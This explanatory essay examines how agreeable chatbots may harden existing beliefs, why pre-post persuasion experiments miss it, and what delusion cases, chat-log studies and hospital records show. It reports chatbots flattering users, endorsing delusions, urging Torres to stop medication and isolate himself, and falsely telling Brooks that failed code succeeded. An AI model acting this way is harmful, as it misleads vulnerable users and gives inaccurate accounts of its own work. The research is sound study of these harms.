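# How agreeable chatbots may entrench beliefs, and why persuasion experiments can miss it

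## What does it mean for a chatbot to reinforce a belief rather than change it?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or fair judgement warrant, and the term also covers affirmation and flattery. The more familiar worry is persuasion, which means moving someone's attitude toward a position that the persuader or an experimenter has chosen. Some researchers now argue that chatbots may do more harm by confirming what people already believe than by changing their minds, and that the usual persuasion experiments are poorly suited to detecting this.

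Imagine a bookseller who thinks that a new cycle lane has cut trade on her street. At the start of the month, she rates her agreement with that claim at 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. If her brother showed her a survey of takings on a similar street, where trade held up after a lane went in, she would drop the idea. Over the next four weeks, she discusses the lane with a chatbot most evenings. It helps her draft a letter to the council, gives her reasons for her view and tells her that her instincts are sound. At the end of the month, she rates her agreement at 75 again. When her brother now shows her the survey, she answers that the other street has different customers and that the council paid for the survey. Her rating is the same, but he can no longer talk her out of the belief.

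Anyone who compared the two 75s would conclude that the chatbot had done nothing. Persuasion experiments often make this kind of comparison. A pre-post test measures an attitude before and after a treatment, such as a conversation, and reports the change, usually against a control group. Reinforcement makes an existing belief harder to correct, as happened with the bookseller, or makes it firmer or more extreme. A belief is entrenched when reinforcement over time has left it unmoved by evidence that would once have changed it.

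### Why chatbots agree

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, list several versions: agreeing with false factual claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict, supporting the user's existing politics, and failing to question how the user has framed a situation. Their own experiments use active affirmation of the user's views, whether or not the views deserve it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, define it as alignment with what the user has stated or implied, often at the expense of truth. They observe that a chatbot will probably agree that films are getting longer if a user asks whether they are, and will probably also agree that films are getting shorter if asked that instead. These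 differences affect how to interpret results, because a chatbot that warmly confirms a correct belief is sycophantic if any affirmation counts, but merely accurate under a stricter definition. The belief may grow firmer whichever definition is used.

Batista and Griffiths trace the habit partly to the way developers train chatbots on human approval. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then show people alternative replies to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model that predicts how much people would like a given reply, and they adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, where "reinforcement" means rewarding the model, not strengthening a user's belief. If people rate agreeable replies a little higher than equally good replies that disagree with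 them, the second model will learn that preference and training will pass it on to the chatbot, even if nobody asked for flattery.

People do seem to have that preference. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, and then asked which one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. Choosing a chatbot to keep talking to differs from rating replies for a developer, so this result is not direct evidence about training. An experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues comes closer. Its participants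 rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). A default chatbot, meaning a model as shipped, with no experimental instruction to agree, disagree or persuade, may therefore lean toward agreement even if nobody intended it.

### The parts of an attitude

The bookseller's answer of 75 is only one fact about her attitude. Psychologists who study attitude strength, a field that Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick brought together in a 1995 edited volume, distinguish what a person thinks from how well the attitude lasts, withstands challenges and guides behaviour. The argument about chatbots requires distinguishing four properties. Her position is where her answer falls on the scale. Its extremity is its distance from the midpoint, here 25 points. Her certainty is how sure she is that the answer is right. Her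 resistance to counter-evidence is how little her answer changes when someone gives her good reason to change it. Resistance is harder to measure than the others because someone has to challenge her answer to reveal it.

Extremity is calculated from position, as the distance from the midpoint of the scale, so the two measures are partly dependent. Still, a supporter at 75 on a 0-to-100 scale could move to 25 and be no more extreme than before, or move to 90 without changing sides. Researchers can score the move to 90 as an own-side shift, which counts change as positive when it goes further in the direction the person already leaned. A supporter's move from 75 to 90 and an opponent's move from 25 to 10 then both score plus 15, whereas they would cancel out in a plain average of positions.

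A person can become more certain of a position without changing it. The bookseller might mark 75 with little confidence one month and be quite sure that 75 is right the next. Someone can also be entirely certain of a moderate view. Steve Rathje and colleagues measured extremity and certainty separately in experiments that Iyer summarises. A chatbot instructed to validate people's political views raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04.

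Batista and Griffiths model an idealised reasoner who forms a hunch from some early evidence and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with examples that fit the hunch, and the reasoner mistakes them for independent evidence. With repeated examples, each reasoner grows surer of their initial hunch. But averaged over many such reasoners, the probability of holding each hypothesis stays exactly what it was before the conversation, so a survey of average opinion would find no change. The result assumes that users update perfectly and never suspect that the chatbot selected its examples to fit their hunch, so it shows that the pattern is possible but not how common it is among real people.

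A person's resistance to persuasion can also change while their position stays the same. Persuasion researchers have studied a deliberate version of this, called inoculation, since the 1960s. *Stability as an Outcome in Communication Research* (Long, 2023) explains that an inoculating message presents opposing arguments and refutes them in advance, so that later attempts at persuasion have less effect. Certainty does not determine how resistant someone is. A person may sound very sure but give way when first shown contrary figures, or admit to doubts and still have an excuse for every objection.

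Two beliefs held with equal confidence can differ in how much they resist new evidence. Suppose the bookseller's original 75 rests on four customers, three of whom blamed the lane. By the end of the month she feels she has heard forty accounts, thirty of them blaming the lane, because she has counted the chatbot's repetitions as new customers. Both tallies come to 75%. Now eight real customers tell her that the lane made no difference. Her first tally would have fallen to three in twelve, or 25%, but the inflated one falls only to thirty in forty-eight, about 63%, and she goes on blaming the lane. Her resistance would have been reasonable if all forty accounts had come from real customers, but it is a problem here because it is stronger than her evidence justifies.

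### Reinforcement in earlier media research

Election researchers encountered this problem long before chatbots. The classic account is *The People's Choice*, a 1940s study of Erie County, Ohio, cited here in its Greek edition, *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025). It followed a panel of about 600 people from May to November 1940, during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. The study found that between May and October the campaign reinforced 53% of the panel and converted 8%. The campaign activated another 14%, undecided people who came to support the party that their social background predicted. A further 6% went from having a choice to being undecided, 3% switched to the party their background predicted, and 16% showed no effect.

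The 53% is an upper bound, because Lazarsfeld and colleagues did not measure reinforcement directly. They counted as reinforced everyone whose voting intention was the same in both months, reasoning that no other effect was possible for such people, but acknowledged that not all of them needed reinforcing. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) wrote that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in that study, although the study's table gives a ratio between six and seven. He concluded more generally that the media are "more likely to reinforce than to change". In his 1960 book, which Long quotes, he wrote more carefully of "reinforcement, or at least constancy of opinion".

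In 1980 the communication scholar Gerald Miller divided persuasion into shaping, reinforcing and changing responses. A chatbot that strengthens a belief is persuading under this broad definition, but not in the narrower sense of moving someone toward a chosen position. *Reinforcing Spirals Model* (Slater, 2014) added a loop over time, in which people's attitudes influence what they read and watch, which in turn influences their attitudes. According to Long, Slater expects this loop normally to regulate itself, so that most people's attitudes stay roughly the same.

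Long complains that "reinforcement" came to mean two things in this tradition, an attitude that stays the same and an attitude that grows more extreme. Researchers who look only for change also can't distinguish an attitude that communication kept stable from one it didn't affect. To do that, they need to know what the person would have believed without the chatbot, or with a different one. If a month of ordinary talk with customers would have lowered the bookseller's answer from 75 to 55, but it stayed at 75 with the chatbot, then the chatbot's effect is 20 points.

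Voters in Erie County did much of the filtering themselves. About two thirds of the steady partisans saw and heard more of their own side's propaganda than of the other's, and about one in five met more of the other side's. The party material gave them "an arsenal of political arguments" against their own doubts and their opponents' case, according to a passage quoted by Lowery and De Fleur in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. But a newspaper printed the same editorial for every reader. Batista and Griffiths draw a similar contrast between search engines, which select from existing material, and chatbots, which compose an answer on demand and can fit it to the belief in the question. This is some reason to expect chatbots to reinforce beliefs more strongly than a partisan press does, but the 1940 figures cannot show that they do.

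### The claim in four premises

For chatbots, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Chatbots mostly agree with their users.
2. Agreement makes the users' beliefs firmer, more extreme or harder to correct.
3. The effect accumulates over repeated conversations.
4. Standard pre-post tests do not register it.

There is plenty of evidence that chatbots agree too readily, though saying that they mostly do so may be too strong. Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions, and classed 58% of the exchanges as sycophantic. That figure includes exchanges in which the user was right and the model moved to the correct answer. Batista and Griffiths report that models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models affirmed users' actions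 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. However, Rathje and colleagues expected default GPT-4o to make political attitudes more extreme and found no significant increase. Newer models have since replaced all of those that Fanous and colleagues tested, so the rates they found are a poor guide to how current models behave.

The increases in extremity and certainty that Rathje and colleagues found support the idea that agreement strengthens beliefs. They were only a few points after a brief conversation, so their importance depends largely on whether they add up over time. The most alarming possibility is a delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other over a long exchange and confidence in a false belief grows, as in the reported cases of chatbot-fed delusion. But in a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 participants,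 certainty stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session, and users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than users of the neutral one. Participants discussed personal matters such as relationships and habits with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier sessions, so I would not extend the result to political beliefs or to chatbots with long memories. It does count against the assumption that certainty simply builds over time.

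A measure of someone's position cannot detect a change in their resistance to giving it up, but what a test detects also depends on what experimenters choose to ask. Rathje and colleagues asked about certainty and found a difference, so a before-and-after design can detect at least one kind of hardening.

People who make this argument may be defending either of two conclusions. The modest one is that reinforcement is real and standard tests miss it. This would be true even if the effects never accumulated, as long as someone's belief hardened over a single evening and no test recorded it. The strong one is that chatbots do more total harm by reinforcing beliefs than by changing them. That requires the effects to accumulate, or to be very numerous if they are small, and it also requires a comparison with persuasion that the four premises do not supply.

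Comparing how many people were reinforced with how many were converted does not show which effect matters more. In Erie County, several times as many people were reinforced as converted, but each conversion moved a vote from one side to the other, while reinforcing a partisan who would have stayed loyal anyway did not change the vote. Reinforcement can also be harmless or useful, as when a parent becomes harder to talk out of a well-founded trust in vaccines. The strong conclusion therefore depends on how many beliefs chatbots strengthen beyond what the evidence supports, and on what people do as a result. The modest conclusion, that the standard tests miss reinforcement, makes both harder to establish, because those tests cannot be used to show that reinforcement is large.

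## What do the reported cases of chatbot-fed delusion show?

Much of the public worry about chatbots and belief comes from cases in which long conversations ended in a delusion, which psychiatrists usually define as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots harmed them, has recorded almost 300 such cases. The paper also cites reporting that links the serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

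A delusion, defined that way, is close to an entrenched belief, so these cases may be extreme examples of reinforcement, but only if the user already held the belief before the conversation. If the belief formed during the conversation, the chatbot helped to change the user's mind, and measuring the user's beliefs before and after could have detected the change.

### Eugene Torres

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, began using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a digital copy of the world run by a powerful computer. Kashmir Hill reported his story in The New York Times, and The Star reprinted it as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). The forum post *AI* quotes ChatGPT's reply that he had touched on an intuition many people share, "that something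 about reality feels off, scripted or staged". ChatGPT then asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch. According to Hill, Torres answered that it hadn't really, but that he did sense a wrongness about the world.

ChatGPT soon seemed to confirm the theory and told Torres that he was "one of the Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within, as Ha (2025) recounts in *Spiraling with ChatGPT*. It also encouraged him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends, and he followed the advice. Hill reported that Torres eventually grew suspicious and confronted ChatGPT, which said it had lied to him and manipulated him. He kept talking to it and came to believe it was sentient.

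Hill wrote in the report's opening sentence that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that the report gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Gruber is right that nobody knows what Torres would have come to believe without ChatGPT. But "fed" covers both endorsing a vague unease that Torres brought to the conversation and giving him the idea that he was a Breaker. That idea appeared in ChatGPT's replies, and nothing in the report suggests that he held it beforehand.

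### Allan Brooks

The case of Allan Brooks is better documented, because he gave reporters his entire conversation history. Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, with no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former board member of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reviewed the transcript for The New York Times. She identified this as the point where the replies turned from straightforward to flattering, according to DT Next's reprint of the investigation, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that he had "pierced the veil", according to *Man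 vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a day-by-day account of the case.

Brooks had doubts from the first night. He had not finished high school, and he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and cited Leonardo da Vinci as another person without a formal education. Friends who saw his screenshots were enthusiastic too. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time.

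By then Brooks and ChatGPT had developed a theory of numbers that change over time, which ChatGPT named chronoarithmics. ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory had broken the encryption that protects global payments. ChatGPT had written some real programs to attempt this, made little progress and reported success anyway. Brooks, who could not read the code, wrote to security agencies in Canada and the United States to warn them.

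Almost nobody replied to Brooks, and ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious. When his older brother told him that he seemed manic, with delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT wrote a long message that included a section on why he was not, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Like the bookseller who dismissed the survey of takings, Brooks now had an answer to each piece of contrary evidence, but his answers came from ChatGPT.

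Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini. His first questions were leading, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the theory as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%". He copied each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until he stopped believing the theory and ChatGPT wrote that none of it was real.

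Gemini seems to have done better because it was given the whole story at once. When the Times reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation and had them write the next reply, both confirmed his breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. The way the episode ended also makes it harder to claim that his belief was entrenched. He had held on to it through his brother's warning and nine days in which almost none of the experts he wrote to replied, but he gave it up within about an hour of getting a neutral answer from a source he trusted. The belief had lasted partly because a chatbot was always available to rebut the next objection.

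### Did the chatbot strengthen a belief or help to build one?

Brooks had no theory of changing numbers on 5 May. According to Milton, he did feel that he was capable of more, and he told ChatGPT early on that he had always felt destined for something greater. ChatGPT could reinforce that feeling, but his belief that he had made a mathematical discovery was new. If a researcher had asked him on 5 May and again on 20 May how far he agreed that he had made one, his answer would have moved from one end of the scale to somewhere near the other, so a before-and-after test of his attitude would have recorded a huge effect.

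If Brooks's belief hardened in a way that such a test could miss, it did so later. He largely believed in the theory after the first week. A rating taken then might have been much the same as one taken a week later, although by the second he had learned how to explain away his brother's reaction. Both famous cases began with a conversation that created a belief, and only their later stages resemble what the reinforcement argument describes, so they are poor examples of harm that a persuasion experiment would overlook.

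Psychiatrists have published cases of delusions that began before heavy chatbot use and of delusions that seem to have begun during it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He started spending most of his evenings with a chatbot only after treatment had begun. In a case from California, a 26-year-old woman became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through GPT-4o. According to Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*, Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the case report, had her chat logs and found no trace of the idea before a night of intense chatbot use. She had also recently worked a 36-hour shift, had hardly slept and was taking prescribed stimulants. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist who was not involved,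 said it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already forming.

The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors have proposed four categories for such cases, which he discusses in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy, and an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. It is a co-author if it develops a harmful story with the user, and an object if the delusion is about the AI itself. Brooks seems to fit the co-author category best, while the reinforcement argument is mainly about amplifiers.

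### Nineteen people's chat logs

Newspapers report cases of chatbot-fed delusion because they are dramatic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest detailed study of what users and chatbots say to each other in such cases. The researchers collected logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of the 19 answered a call for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

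The team read through the logs and drew up 28 codes for behaviors in the messages, such as declaring romantic interest or dismissing contrary evidence. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. Most codes were applied at a score of seven or more, and the rest at nine or more. Human raters then judged 560 of the messages without seeing the model's labels. The labels matched the raters' majority judgment 77.9% of the time.

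Two participants supplied almost half of the messages, so the rates below are averaged across participants to keep those two from dominating. The last column covers only the checked messages to which the model had applied a code, and counts those where most of the human raters agreed with it.

| What the message did | Sender | Average share of that sender's messages | Human raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
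| Affirmed or endorsed the user's views | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Dismissed contrary evidence | Chatbot | 2.7% | No positive labels to check |

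The paper puts sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another, and press reports also give different totals. The figures for the separate codes are more informative. Affirmation was clearly common. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, because the raters accepted fewer than a third of the labels they checked. The code that matters most for entrenchment, dismissing contrary evidence, was not meaningfully validated. In one log, the chatbot clearly did this when a user brought articles and the views of acquaintances to a discussion of whether it was sentient, but how often this happened across the logs is uncertain.

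Moore and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots heavily and stayed well, so their study can't show whether the 65% rate of affirmation was unusual. It can't show how often heavy use leads to delusion either, because everyone in it had already shown signs of one.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to determine who was leading whom from the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs. Their statistical model treats each delusional message as making later ones more likely, with an effect that fades. It estimates four effects: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on its own later messages. Removing the chatbot's effect on the user made the model fit the data significantly worse.

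A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but took nearly twice as long to halve. On average, the largest influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages, which was nearly three times the size of any other. After ChatGPT told Brooks that his work was revolutionary, for example, that reply became part of the text it used to compose the next one. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp rises in delusional talk, which chatbots then tend to sustain.

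Their result is predictive and doesn't establish cause. Something outside the log, such as a third night without sleep, could lead a user to send delusional messages for hours. If the chatbot agreed during that time, its agreement would appear to cause the later messages. The labels also record what people wrote, not how sure they were, so a user who repeated the same claim with growing conviction would look unchanged. Mehta and colleagues note that it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, in which researchers would vary the chatbot's behaviour and see who became deluded.

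Of the messages that Moore and colleagues could trace to a particular model, 81% came from GPT-4o, which has a reputation for flattery. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of those spirals. This is evidence about what chatbots write once a conversation has already gone wrong, but it doesn't show how their replies affect users' beliefs.

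### How common are these cases?

Hospital records don't depend on people volunteering their stories. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand. Chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

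Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, which is the source of the 61% figure in coverage of the study. Among patients with AI-themed delusions, 8 of 28 were in a first episode, as were 3 of 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Another possible reason for the difference is that clinicians trying to explain a first episode may ask more about what the patient had been doing.

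Few of the patients with a first psychotic episode were new to psychiatric care. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Using the categories Torous helped devise, the researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases and a catalyst in three. These findings fit the idea of reinforcement much better than the stories of Torres and Brooks do. But the raters worked from clinicians' notes without seeing the chats, and the rating system has not been clinically validated.

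The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at the centre. This figure doesn't measure the rate among chatbot users or the share of psychotic episodes that involved a chatbot, and it leaves out patients whose clinicians did not ask or did not write the answer down. Gazeta.ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026) reports that a Danish team found similarly small numbers in the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients. Notes on 38 of them pointed to possible harm from chatbots, including 11 whose delusions had grown worse. Another 32 had used chatbots for informal support or to learn about their condition.

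Clinicians' impressions differ. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients arrive with AI-related delusions. Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but never saw one. Both impressions could be right, because the Vanderbilt count works out at fewer than one case a month in a very large medical centre, and an experienced psychiatrist elsewhere might easily see none.

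The much larger numbers in the press come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 people at the time. Bergson and colleagues write that their own estimate converges with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users with possible signs of illness, whatever the cause, and among hundreds of millions of people some will be psychotic or manic in any week whether or not they use a chatbot. The figure shows how many vulnerable people may be talking to ChatGPT, not how many became ill, or more convinced of a delusion, because of it.

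### Which came first?

A record of long chatbot conversations followed by a breakdown doesn't by itself show that the conversations caused the breakdown, because the person may have turned to the chatbot when he was already becoming deluded. For example, a man who has begun to suspect his neighbours of spying on him might spend his evenings with a chatbot because his friends are tired of hearing about it.

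Some evidence suggests that people seek out chatbots in this way. In *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports a survey of 1,055 people who completed a standard inventory of delusional ideas and answered questions about their use of AI. People who scored higher on the inventory were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that others around them had dismissed. The correlation was moderate (0.37, or about 14% of the variation between people). People with higher scores were also more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used chatbots (a correlation of 0.42).

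This finding weakens the simple claim that chatbots cause delusions, but it is some of the best evidence for the reinforcement argument. The people it describes already hold a belief that others have challenged, and they go to a chatbot for agreement. If the chatbot agrees, they may lose the pressure that would have corrected them. In the same research, 44.5% of users said that AI made them more certain of their important beliefs, and 4.8% said that it made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. These are all self-reports from one point in time, and CIP did not follow anyone to see whether a belief became firmer. The delusion-prone users also tended to be suspicious of the AI's unwavering support, which may have made that support less persuasive.

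Drugs and lack of sleep make the cases even harder to interpret. Torres was taking ketamine. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they attribute his mania to substances. Brooks smoked cannabis heavily and slept little, partly because he stayed up to talk to ChatGPT, and he smoked more as the conversation frightened him. Treating sleep loss and cannabis only as rival explanations would therefore hide some of the harm the chatbot may have done.

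Neither the press cases nor the chat logs can show what the same people would have believed without the chatbot. The hospital series does compare its patients with other people, but the two groups differ in many ways besides chatbot use.

### Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

Clinicians disagree even about the diagnosis in the Brooks case. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist who treated him afterwards did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

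Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the popular label "AI psychosis" is a misnomer. It groups very different conditions together only because a chatbot was involved, and some definitions are loose enough to include worsening anxiety. Delusions about technology are also not new. In 1810 a physician described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler also think that "AI-induced psychosis" makes causation sound far too simple, as "job loss psychosis" would. If chatbots could readily produce psychosis in healthy people, they argue, clinics would be seeing many more cases. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist who reviewed 20 press accounts, prefers "AI-associated delusions" because there is evidence of delusions in these cases but not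 of other psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations.

The choice of name affects what researchers count. If they count only diagnosed psychosis, the harm so far looks rare. But someone like Brooks, whose therapist believed he was never psychotic, might never appear in a psychiatric record. The same is true of anyone who can no longer be talked out of an ordinary false belief, and the reinforcement argument is about such people far more than it is about patients with psychosis.

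Nielsen and Osler also argue that chatbots can damage more than a user's beliefs. Other people give us a sense of a shared world partly by resisting and correcting us. A chatbot can feel like another person, but it adapts to the user, who may still feel anchored in common reality while living in an increasingly private one. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift", and it need not involve psychosis or any particular false belief. Brooks played the theory down to his brother, withdrew from his sons and spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT. Asking him how certain he was of chronoarithmics would have captured none of that. Nielsen and Osler's account is philosophical and doesn't include a way to measure the drift. The secrecy in CIP's survey is consistent with existential drift, but people who expect ridicule for their beliefs have reason to be secretive even without a chatbot.

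## How can a persuasion experiment miss a belief that hardens?

Unlike hospital notes and chat logs, experiments can show what people would have believed without a chatbot. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else, then compare the two groups' opinions. These experiments have shown that chatbots are good at changing people's minds. But researchers mostly designed them to measure changes of mind, so someone who comes to hold the same opinion more firmly may appear unaffected by the chatbot.

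### A standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant received a random political issue, answered three questions about their attitude to it on scales from 0 to 100, and wrote a short explanation of their view.

The participant then exchanged messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned side, whatever the participant thought. They had also given it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, supplying plenty of facts, or simply being as persuasive as possible. Participants had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or about nine minutes, and then answered the same three questions again.

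A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers compared the two groups' average final ratings, adjusting for their starting ratings. For example, if people who talked to the chatbot finish at 59 on average and the controls finish at 50, the chatbot has moved people by nine points.

That is close to what happened. The average effect was 9.4 points toward the assigned stance, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it at the start. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers told chatbots to focus on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told them only to be persuasive. But the chatbots' claims also became less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time otherwise. Giving the chatbot personal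 information about the participant added less than half a point.

### How long the effect lasts

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They used a similar design, with ten political issues, to compare chatbots with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The chatbots were more persuasive than every group of humans.

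In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). Among these people, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

About a seventh of the chatbots' effect therefore remained, which is somewhat reassuring about the risk from a single persuasive conversation. But both figures measure how far people had moved toward a stance a researcher chose. They don't measure how firmly people held their existing opinions, or whether the conversation made those opinions firmer.

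A much smaller study found no fading over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot argued for a lower rating if they had given more than 5 and a higher one if they had given less. If they had given exactly 5, it chose a side at random. For the other four acts, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

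Ratings that started on the severe side averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 straight after it, and 6.8 when participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. Ratings that started on the lenient side rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant.

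Some of this movement might have happened anyway. When people answer the same question twice, their extreme answers tend to move back toward the middle, because some were extreme by chance. Here that drift would look like persuasion, since the chatbot almost always pushed in the same direction. The average rating hardly changed after the neutral conversations, but it could have hidden the drift, because high ratings moving down and low ratings moving up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this explanation out. Even so, their experiment couldn't have found hardening caused by agreement, because they programmed the chatbot to argue against the participant's side.

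### Opposite shifts cancel out

Suppose researchers ask everyone in the bookseller's town how strongly they agree that the cycle lane has hurt trade. Half the residents answer 70 and the other half answer 30. Each resident then talks to a chatbot that takes their side, and their rating moves three points further from the middle, to 73 or 27.

The mean rating is 50 both before and after the conversations, so the average change is zero. But the own-side shift is +3, and the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the mean, rises from 20 to 23. All of these numbers come from the same ratings, so researchers would miss the chatbot's effect only if they reported the average alone.

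In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, opposite shifts in belief were less likely to cancel out, because each chatbot had an assigned stance and the researchers counted movement toward that stance as positive. Cancellation becomes a serious problem when a chatbot takes its position from the user. The more evenly the chatbot agrees with both sides, the less its influence appears in the average shift.

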